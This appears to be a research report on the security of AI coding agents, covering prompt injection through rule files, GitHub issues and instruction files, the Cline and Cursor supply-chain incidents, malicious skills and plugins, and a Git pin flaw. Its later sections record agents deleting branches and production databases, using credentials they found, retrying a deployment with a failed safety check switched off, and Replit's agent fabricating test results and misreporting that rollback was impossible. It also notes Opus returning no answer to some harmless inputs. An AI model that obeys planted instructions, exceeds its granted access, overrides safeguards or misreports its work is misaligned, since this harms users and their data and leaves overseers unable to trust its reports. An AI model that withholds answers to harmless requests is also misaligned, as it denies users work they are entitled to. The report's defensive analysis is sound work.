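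Rule files remain an especially effective route for hostile instructions. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), text planted in these files steered agents towards a made-up package name. The attack worked on 31% to 59% of tasks in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant product tested, and on up to 98% in Cursor. Rule files exist to instruct the agent, so it is reasonable for the agent to trust them.

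In the most recent test, Nakibly and Babo exposed five current models to the 43 real-life attacks they had found, using imitation tools that recorded each requested action without performing it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with 8 of the 43. Each model gave only one response per attack, so attacks that needed several exchanges could not succeed. Resistance again had a drawback. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and in 6 it still returned none after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

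However, two demonstrations succeeded against agents with their automatic checks switched on. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes text spread through a library's source code that took over both Claude Code and Codex when a user asked them to check the library for security problems. The researcher Johann Rehberger reports an 80% success rate in getting Claude Code with Opus 5 to run harmful code, although Willison (2026) later accepted that this attack misled the agent about its surroundings and did not rely on planted instructions. Neither demonstration gives a success rate for ordinary use, because each shows only that a skilled person found a way in. But both attackers adapted their methods to the product, which the Trajectory Labs scenarios did not do.

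### Agents that anyone can write to

On a public project, an agent in a build pipeline reads text from strangers, and nobody is there to answer permission prompts. Typically, somebody files an issue, GitHub starts the pipeline automatically, and the harness puts the issue's text into the prompt of an agent that sorts or labels it. The agent may have a token for the repository and a shell on the pipeline's machine. An attacker needs only a free GitHub account and doesn't have to persuade a developer to download anything.

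In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found about 30,300 pipeline files on GitHub that mention Anthropic's ready-made agent for such work, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. They built temporary repositories and ran attacks in working pipelines, because simulations leave out details that determine whether an attack works, such as where the pipeline stores its token. AgentDojo, the best of three simulated tests they compared, rated 10 of 14 working attacks as harmless.

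The attacks came either in the text of an issue or pull request, or in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that an outsider had added to the proposed version of the project. The pipeline fetches that version for review, and the harness loads the file as if the project's owners had written it. Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attempt to steal credentials or sway a review through issue or pull request text, but both instruction-file attacks worked on all three. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack. Each attack was run only five times, and five failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

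In one of the instruction-file attacks, the proposed change contained a security flaw, and the added file contained a message to the reviewing agent that another team was responsible for that type of code. Claude did not report the flaw in its review, but did when the researchers left the file out. The attack used no stolen credential or shell command.

Isbarov and colleagues then measured what several defences cost, using nine attacks and five harmless reviews.

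| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Harmless reviews that still worked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the repository token off the disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these measures | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line of configuration and had no downside in these tests. Restricting automatic review to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It also excludes newcomers, whose changes many open-source projects most want help reviewing.

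Attackers already target these agents. Of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, 39 were in issues and 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them had studied the pipeline first. Some of the attacks were probably security researchers' tests, but a successful test can expose the same secrets. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

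The choice of model also matters. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to pick a small, cheap model, and seven of the eight attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna targeted issue-sorting agents. Removing hidden comments before the model saw the text stopped all eight attacks. Removing every hidden comment would disrupt the many projects that use them to coordinate their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo suggest removing only those written by outsiders.

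### The Cline case

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had a pipeline of this kind. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its maintainers added an agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing an issue, and it could run shell commands. Its permissions let it read the repository and edit issues but not change the code. However, it shared a cache (a store of files that pipelines reuse to save time) with the nightly process that published new versions. An attacker who took over the agent could plant files in the cache, and the publishing process would later run them with access to Cline's release credentials.

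The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but the maintainers did not act on the report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a timeline showing that an outside account had opened and closed several test issues by 31 January, so somebody else may already have been probing the agent. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Within half an hour, the maintainers had removed the vulnerable pipelines and begun to replace their credentials. However, they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry through which Cline distributes its command-line program. The management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

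On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. It was identical to the previous release except for a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. It stayed available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it and no sign that anyone had taken user data. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the issue-sorting agent, and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly process. It doesn't document the theft itself, so prompt injection is the likely but unconfirmed first step.

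Prompt injection led to the release only in combination with a shared cache, a report that went unanswered for more than five weeks and a mistake in replacing a token. Cline concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text in a pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in pipelines that handle release credentials and given up long-lived npm tokens. Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

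## Malicious plugins, skills, extensions and packages

The people who installed Cline's unauthorised release did nothing unusual, and their agents did not have to read any hostile text. Developers take the same risk with every plugin, skill, editor extension and package they add, and their agents now choose some of the packages.

Malicious code can reach users in three ways. An attacker can publish a malicious item and wait for people to install it. An attacker can also replace an item that people already trust, as happened with Cline. Or the agent can choose a malicious package, or a package name that doesn't exist until an attacker registers it. A defence against one of these may not stop the others. Scanning new uploads doesn't protect a user whose trusted extension is later replaced. Pinning an approved version can prevent that replacement, but it doesn't help if the version was malicious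 from the start.

### What an add-on contains and who checks it

| Add-on | What it contains | Who checks it | What it can do once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts | Automatic scanners at some registries | Steer the agent, and run scripts with the user's access |
| Plugin | A bundle of skills, commands, hooks and tool servers | The marketplace's owner, who may review one version | Run programs with the user's access, some of them without any decision by the model |
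| Editor extension | Program code | The marketplace that distributes it | Run with the user's access when the editor starts |
| Package | Program code | Usually nobody before publication, unless the team keeps an approved list | Run with the user's access during installation or use |

Instructions are harder to check than code, because telling an agent to collect the project's settings may be harmless in one skill and part of a theft in another.

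The user normally makes only one decision, which is whether to install the add-on. Red Hat (2026) describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts a tool server. The user never approved each step separately: "They consented to an install." Companies could restrict their staff to reviewed add-ons, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that they overwhelmingly use open community marketplaces. AIR sells a vetted alternative, so it has an interest in that finding.

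### Malicious skills in public registries

According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of the registry. ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined much larger collections and found far lower shares.

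| Study | Skills in the collection | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 that concealed their purpose | 0.06% |

Cisco's figures imply a registry of only about 4,000 skills, small enough for a single campaign to fill a large part of it. Most malicious skills seem to come from a few prolific attackers. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise attributes the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. The measured share of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on when the researchers took their snapshot and whether they counted copies separately.

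The low percentages are also minimums. *MalSkills* manually reviewed only the 620 skills that its detector had flagged, so it would have missed any malicious skills the detector overlooked. *Technical Report* (2026), another scan of ClawHub, confirmed 76 malicious skills but did not review everything its detectors had flagged, for lack of time.

A share of listings is a poor measure of a user's risk, since most listings have few users and a popular one may have thousands. AIR says it built a malicious skill as an experiment, and that the skill spread until the company could control more than 26,000 agents. As a single listing, that skill would barely change any of the percentages above.

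Registries scan the skills they distribute. ClawHub uses its own moderation system and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Skills.sh uses products from three security companies. Yet *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries with such checks. According to *Context Matters* (2026), scanners also flagged 46.8% of skills at ClawHub as suspicious, 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. Even if Cisco's 20% applied to all of ClawHub, more than half of the flags there would be false alarms, and users have little reason to avoid a particular skill when nearly half of them carry a warning.

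Registries seem to remove a skill once someone confirms that it is malicious. They took down all 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* reported. But removal doesn't undo what a skill has already done on a user's machine.

### The Cursor marketplace incident

On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced a trusted extension in the marketplace that Cursor runs for its code editor, a modified version of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The marketplace draws on a public registry, Open VSX, and includes an Anthropic extension that lets developers use Claude Code inside the editor.

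According to Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, the marketplace supplied a tampered copy of that extension for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The copy had the real extension's name. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the attacker inserted 66 lines ahead of the genuine code. The added code collected details about the machine, including the names, but not the values, of environment variables that looked like credentials, and tried to set up lasting remote access.

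The remote login could not have worked on most Windows and macOS machines, because it required administrator rights that the extension lacked and the attacker's code contained errors. But an extension could have read the cloud keys in the developer's home folder without those rights, so the attacker's choices and mistakes seem to have limited the damage more than any defence did. Cursor told affected users to replace every credential that an attacker could have reached from the machine.

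Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of past agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of the records still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker found more data there, including a credential for the marketplace's cache, and then put the tampered extension directly into the cache.

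The tampered extension could have targeted any popular tool, but session records are a more recent weak point. They can contain anything the agent read or printed, so a password that appears once while an agent debugs a login can remain in a company's training data long afterward.

Cursor removed the tampered copy, shut down the whole extension marketplace, and had the company hosting the attacker's server take it offline. It then replaced its keys, checked that the other extensions were authentic and rebuilt the marketplace. Anthropic published a new version of the extension through Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. Uninstalling the tampered copy didn't fully clean a machine, because separate scripts stayed behind and kept running. Microsoft said that its own marketplace and the npm version of Claude Code had never distributed the malicious code (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace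 breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

On the first day, Cursor estimated that the incident had affected at most 5,000 users. In November, after adding a second version of the extension to its warning, it kept that figure but described it as the number of users who "potentially received" the malicious copy. The figure is therefore an upper limit on exposure, and far fewer machines may have run the code.

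In the November account, Cursor's discovery of the intruder comes before the publication of the extension. If that order is chronological, the attacker still had a working marketplace credential while Cursor was replacing its keys, much as Cline's exposed npm token still worked after Cline's clean-up. Both tampered releases were available for less than half a day. A developer who waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided both, but would also get genuine security fixes a day late. Automatic updates remove that delay, and Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, a group that analysed the extension, told The Hacker News that anyone whose Claude Code updated automatically could have received the malware.

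### Why a pin needs a check

A common defence against replacement is a pin, a record of the exact version that someone has approved. Many plugins come from Git repositories. Git computes a 40-character identifier for each commit from its contents and history, so changed code gets a different identifier. A marketplace can list a plugin with the identifier of the commit it reviewed, so that later changes to the repository should not affect what users install.

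In September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not properly enforce such pins, a flaw it called Plugin4Shell. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which code they received. Git also lets a repository's owner name versions of the code, and whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such names to make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code while the marketplace still listed the reviewed version.

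To close the gap, the agent can use Git to get the identifier of the code it actually downloaded, compare it with the pin and refuse to install the plugin if they differ. The marketplace can't do this check, because the agent fetches the code itself. A marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that forbid the misleading names, but AIR says this would not protect Gemini CLI.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the replacement without any action by the user. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository, by writing the plugin, stealing the maintainer's account or acquiring an abandoned project. AIR's earlier research suggests that this is realistic. It reports takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent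 ecosystem is less convincing, since the Cline release came seven months earlier.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status of the fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | In version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, although the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | In version 0.146.0, with an entry in the list of changes |
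| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found none in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product for most users |

As of 18 September the flaw also had no CVE identifier, the public number used to track known vulnerabilities, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Security teams often use both to decide what to update. A company that held back Claude Code updates until the release notes mentioned a security fix would have had no reason to install this one.

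Even a properly checked pin guarantees only that the installed code matches the approved code. If the approved version is malicious, the user still gets malicious code. Red Hat warns that without a pin, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

### Packages that the agent chooses

When a developer asks for a feature that needs an outside library, the agent often chooses the library. The model generates the package name as it does any other text, so it can produce a plausible name that belongs to no real package. Usually this does no harm, because the registry has nothing under that name, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. The attack works only if models invent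 the same name repeatedly, because registering a name that never comes up again gains the attacker nothing.

The previous section's high success rates for made-up package names come from agents that had read a malicious rule file. They measure how easily an attacker can steer an agent towards a chosen name, not how often agents invent package names in ordinary work.

AI code editors can recommend extensions that don't exist in the marketplace they use, even when no model has made them up. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports the security company Koi's finding that four editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions but downloaded extensions from Open VSX, where many of the listed ones were missing. Anyone could have claimed the unused publisher names there and uploaded malware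 under them.

An installed skill can also change which package an agent chooses. Prompt Security, which sells protection for AI tools, demonstrated this with a plugin from an unofficial marketplace, advertised as a dependency helper. Whenever a user's request involved a particular well-known Python library, the plugin's instructions led Claude Code to install a substitute. The user had asked for the right package, so only checking what the agent installed would have exposed the swap.

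Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has described an intrusion at an unnamed software-as-a-service company. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), the company's coding assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and somebody accepted the recommendation. The attacker then used the developer's active session to install an information-stealing program hidden in a package from PyPI, the main registry for Python. The attacker also stole tokens for the company's GitHub account.

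The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that copies itself) that had already spread through npm packages in 2025. It reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories and stole secrets and product source code. The attacker also poisoned a package the company published under its own name. Another employee installed it, causing a second infection.

Mandiant's public case study doesn't disclose when this happened or how the attacker took control of the session, so it is unclear how much the assistant contributed. The attacker may have manipulated it into recommending the poisoned software, or the software may simply have looked like a good match for the task. As far as the published account shows, the second infection didn't depend on an assistant, because an employee installed a package from a source the company had good reason to trust.

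Mandiant recommends three controls:

- Check packages that an AI tool recommends against an approved list and against cryptographic checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents.
- Keep long-lived tokens and other secrets where extensions can't read them directly.
- Download packages through an internal repository that the company controls.

An approved list would block an invented name, because nobody would have approved it. A checksum would catch a replaced file if the expected value were stored where the attacker couldn't change it. Neither would have reliably stopped the second infection, because a company's own packages are probably on its approved list.

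### What is new about these attacks

The underlying weakness, that developers run strangers' code with their own access, is older than coding agents. Attackers have long published malicious packages, imitated popular names and stolen maintainers' accounts. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of the malicious skills it examined apply familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Like earlier malicious packages, they steal credentials, copy out data and run the attacker's commands. The malware in the tampered Claude Code extension was also of a familiar kind and would have worked just as well in an extension that formatted text.

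Much of the access is also old, but more tools can now use it. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 81% of respondents said that their AI tools or agents could write to code repositories. A worm like Shai-Hulud spreads by changing repositories, so an agent's session is a useful source of the permission it needs.

Speed is plausibly a new risk factor, because an agent can choose, install and run a package within one task, which leaves the developer less time to notice an unfamiliar name. However, these incidents don't measure the effect of speed. The published account of the Mandiant case doesn't show that the attack would have failed if the developer had found the same package through a web search. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's judgement that the rapid adoption of these tools has significantly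 expanded supply-chain risk. More installations and more access could explain that increase, even if each installation is no more dangerous than before.

Malicious add-ons can now exploit the agent in ways that older packages could not. A skill takes effect while the agent is working on a user's task, so an attacker can present theft as part of the work. *MalSkillBench* gives the example of describing credential access as authentication setup. Malware can also use the agent as a new place to persist. One skill in *MalSkillBench* was set to run again whenever the agent started a session, and The Hacker News reported that an npm worm planted hooks for Claude Code and VS Code in August. A developer who checks only the programs that start with the computer would miss both.

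Malware that uses the victim's own agent to carry out the attack is the clearest departure from older attacks. Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, describes a campaign in which an attacker broke into the build pipeline of the security scanner Trivy and stole credentials for an extension marketplace. The attacker then published an extension that started the major coding agents with their permission checks off and prompted them to collect keys. Careful permission settings offer little protection against this, because a program running under the developer's account can start a new session with different settings.

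Unlike ordinary malware, such an attack works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the same campaign, the attacker replaced the instruction file of a project that used Claude Code to review changes. Within 82 seconds, Claude Code detected the planted instructions and refused to follow them. According to Pillar, no other control stopped an attack in progress during the campaign.

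## Damage the agent causes without an attacker

An overeager or mistaken agent can delete a production database even when every instruction came from its own user and every tool is genuine. This usually happens when the request is vague, the agent guesses its scope wrong, a credential is within reach, and the action is hard to undo.

### How "clean up old branches" became a deletion

In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history that can exist on the developer's computer, on the team's server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

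Listing the branches changed nothing, but the request did not say which copies the user meant, and the agent had already chosen the ones on the server. It also used a pattern to decide which branches were "old". That word might mean untouched for months or already merged into the main version, and a branch that is old in one sense can contain a colleague's unfinished work.

Up to this point the agent had only made guesses, and it could have shown the user the list and asked. Instead, it ran the delete command as if its guesses were the user's decisions. It didn't have the authority to do this, because the user had asked for a clean-up but had never approved removing those branches from the shared server.

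Anthropic's action classifier would now block the command, because under its policy anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. An agent would be useless if every choice needed approval, including which files to open, so Anthropic lets reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier.

In other entries, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, tried to change the structure of a production database, and retried a deployment with a failed safety check switched off. OpenAI has reported similar behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user asked only to keep a job alive and the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

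### Two lost databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, during a declared freeze on all changes, the agent ran unauthorised commands against the live database and erased records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *Coding Agent Security*, kenhuangus's survey of incidents, which the security company Reva AI sponsored.

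The agent could do this because it had write access to the live database. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no technical control enforced it. The agent also made up test results and wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improve the rollback tools and add a planning mode that can't touch live systems.

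PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on, lost its production database and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. According to founder Jer Crane's account, as summarised by kenhuangus, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system, when a credential didn't match. The agent searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway. The volume contained both the database and its backups.

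The agent was able to cause this loss because the token allowed it to delete production storage. Nobody had given the agent that token for the task, but it was in a file the agent could read. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to an instruction that didn't enforce the limit to staging. A clearer instruction might have helped, but an explicit freeze hadn't stopped Replit's agent.

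The Cursor agent later wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." A model generates such a statement after the event, like any other text, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. The order of the actions is more informative, because it shows that the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it without asking anyone.

### Carrying on instead of asking

In tests, agents often keep working after they have evidence that they need outside help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added twelve kinds of obstacle to repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. They ran 19,371 trials with eight models. In nearly every run that needed outside help, the agent had found enough evidence to show that it was needed. A third of these runs still continued until they used up their budget, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after that evidence was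 available. Giving agents a tool to ask for help cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, although some models did not use it.

Agents also tend to make changes when none are needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they edited it in 35% to 65% of cases.

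Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Results improved only when the instruction also allowed the agents to stop if there was nothing to fix. Sonnet then correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%.

The same instruction did harm when the earlier fix was incomplete and the code still needed repair, because it reduced the share of these cases in which Sonnet edited the code from 29.3% to 18.7%. The researchers suspect that the bias towards action comes from training, because most training tasks require a change. An unnecessary edit to a project file is usually easy to undo, but the same bias is more dangerous when the agent can delete a database.

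### Vague requests and wrong targets

Ji and colleagues tested which kind of vagueness matters most by writing 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents ran without permission prompts.

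Unclear targets caused by far the most damage. When the request fully named the target, the agent acted on a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. This rose to 75.1% with the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". The agent was about as likely to act when the damage would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Across five combinations of agent and model, agents went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The study's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often took no action. Most of the models were small, and newer versions have since replaced them.

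How often an agent asked a question depended on the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% in OpenCode. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checkers in three coding agents also often missed unstated limits, wrongly approving 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions.

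*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which an agent received a casual request to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the credentials.

Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. On paired scenarios, removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0% to 17.1%. The harness mattered at least as much. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, to 27.7% in the worst of the other products. These figures are useful for comparing products, but they overstate how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because the researchers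 kept only scenarios that could tell careless agents from careful ones.

Users rarely write out such limits, and one alternative is to have the model work them out. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the files an agent would need to read, change or run for each of 120 tasks. The models often left out access the task required and granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Results improved when the model first thought through the task to draft a generous list, then checked each entry separately.

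### SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 716 development tasks in three scenarios. In each task, the obvious way to fulfil a reasonable request can cause harm. The study tested 13 models in isolated copies of realistic projects and judged them by the commands they ran and the resulting state of the project.

| Scenario | Source of the danger | Tasks | Harmful runs, average of 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
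|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hostile instructions hidden in project files or tool output | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 64.0% |
| B | The agent's own choice of a risky method, with no attacker | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| C | A request that the project's own files show to be unsafe | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 66.5% |

In scenario B, for example, an agent might reset a whole database when a small, targeted change would do. In scenario C, a user might ask for a database reset that would be routine on a test system, but a configuration file shows that the system is in production. Opus 4.6 did better when it faced hidden attacks than when it had to choose a safe method itself, which suggests that a model's ability to resist prompt injection doesn't make it cautious in ordinary tasks.

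The percentages are high partly because of how Hu and colleagues calculated them. They excluded runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily, and they scored runs mainly with fixed rules for harmful commands and changes. A second model could add violations the rules had missed, but it could not remove any they had flagged by mistake.

A later study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), corrected some of those false alarms. It used a revised scorer on 682 of the tasks, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the main agent. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks under six existing systems for controlling an agent's commands, and in 6.7% under the study's own system. These are the newest SABER scores, but they don't show that agents have become safer since the first study, because the model, scorer, set of tasks and controls all changed.

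### What happens in real sessions

Benchmarks like these contain more traps than ordinary work does. Lim and Neo tried to make their test more like ordinary work by cutting 100 real coding sessions partway through and having a model simulate the user and the tool results from there. They tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3.

- When the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.
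- When the user only asked questions, the models changed files anyway in 6 to 31 of 100.
- When file protection prevented an edit, all three models usually overrode it, though an explicit project rule stopped two of them.

Average overreach was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. The credential figure may be too low because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's credential. The figure for questions includes edits to comments and notes, which a human reviewer didn't count as overreach.

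The best evidence on actual damage comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026), which analysed logs of 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. About nine in ten led only to lost effort and trust. The damage was easy to reverse in another 1,361 episodes and hard to reverse in 11. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation.

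That is roughly one episode of lasting damage per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company that runs 100 sessions a day would have one about every 19 days. But the estimate is very rough. A model assigned the severity labels and agreed with human experts in only 64% of the cases they checked. The logs come only from developers who made their sessions public, and these logs leave out any damage that the developer didn't mention to the agent.

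### Whether people do any better

An accident caused by an agent does not by itself show that agents are more dangerous than the people who would otherwise do the work. People deleted production databases long before coding agents existed. An engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab did so in 2017, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that accident. Developers also misread requests, mistake one server for another and use whichever password works.

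None of these studies gave the same tasks to human developers, so they can't settle the question. A fair comparison would need several things:

- The same requests and access for both, with the same opportunity to ask questions.
- Harm counted per completed task and also in total. An agent that caused half as many accidents per task but completed ten times as many tasks would cause five times as many accidents.
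- Separate counts for damage that is easy to reverse and damage that isn't.
- Complete records for both. Companies have little reason to publish their employees' mistakes, while a story about an agent that deletes a database attracts attention.
- A third group of developers who supervise agents, since many agents work that way. Where Tang and colleagues could see that a problem had been resolved, the agent had needed the developer's correction in 91% of cases.

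Agents and human developers might pose different risks even if their accident rates turned out equal. Developers' habits vary, but an agent has the same tendencies wherever it is used, so one bad tendency can cause similar accidents at many companies. An agent can also act too fast for a colleague to step in, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS shows.

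## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

A coding agent can delete a database in nine seconds. If the harness shows a permission prompt first, the command does not run until somebody answers. The prompt protects the database only if that person reads it and recognises the danger.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, according to Anthropic. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who read every prompt perfectly would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with only 3% of individual actions.

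The contrast suggests that people do read plans. A plan comes once per task and is written in ordinary English, while an approval prompt may be the fortieth of the day and show only one line of shell code. The contrast doesn't show that users should reject more commands, because many people who send back a plan probably just want the feature built differently.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Anthropic says it makes people much less diligent over time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's alternative to approval prompts and add a second cause of poor review: some users lack the expertise to understand what they are approving. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help a user who can't tell what a command would do.

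### An experiment with planted commands

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

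Testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate the remaining counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person checking the commands the classifier allowed would have caught only six more, for a total of 943. Someone who saw only those few commands might do better than testers who saw dozens, but the study didn't test this.

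Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue could plausibly explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the planted prompt at random, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been those who answered prompts fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

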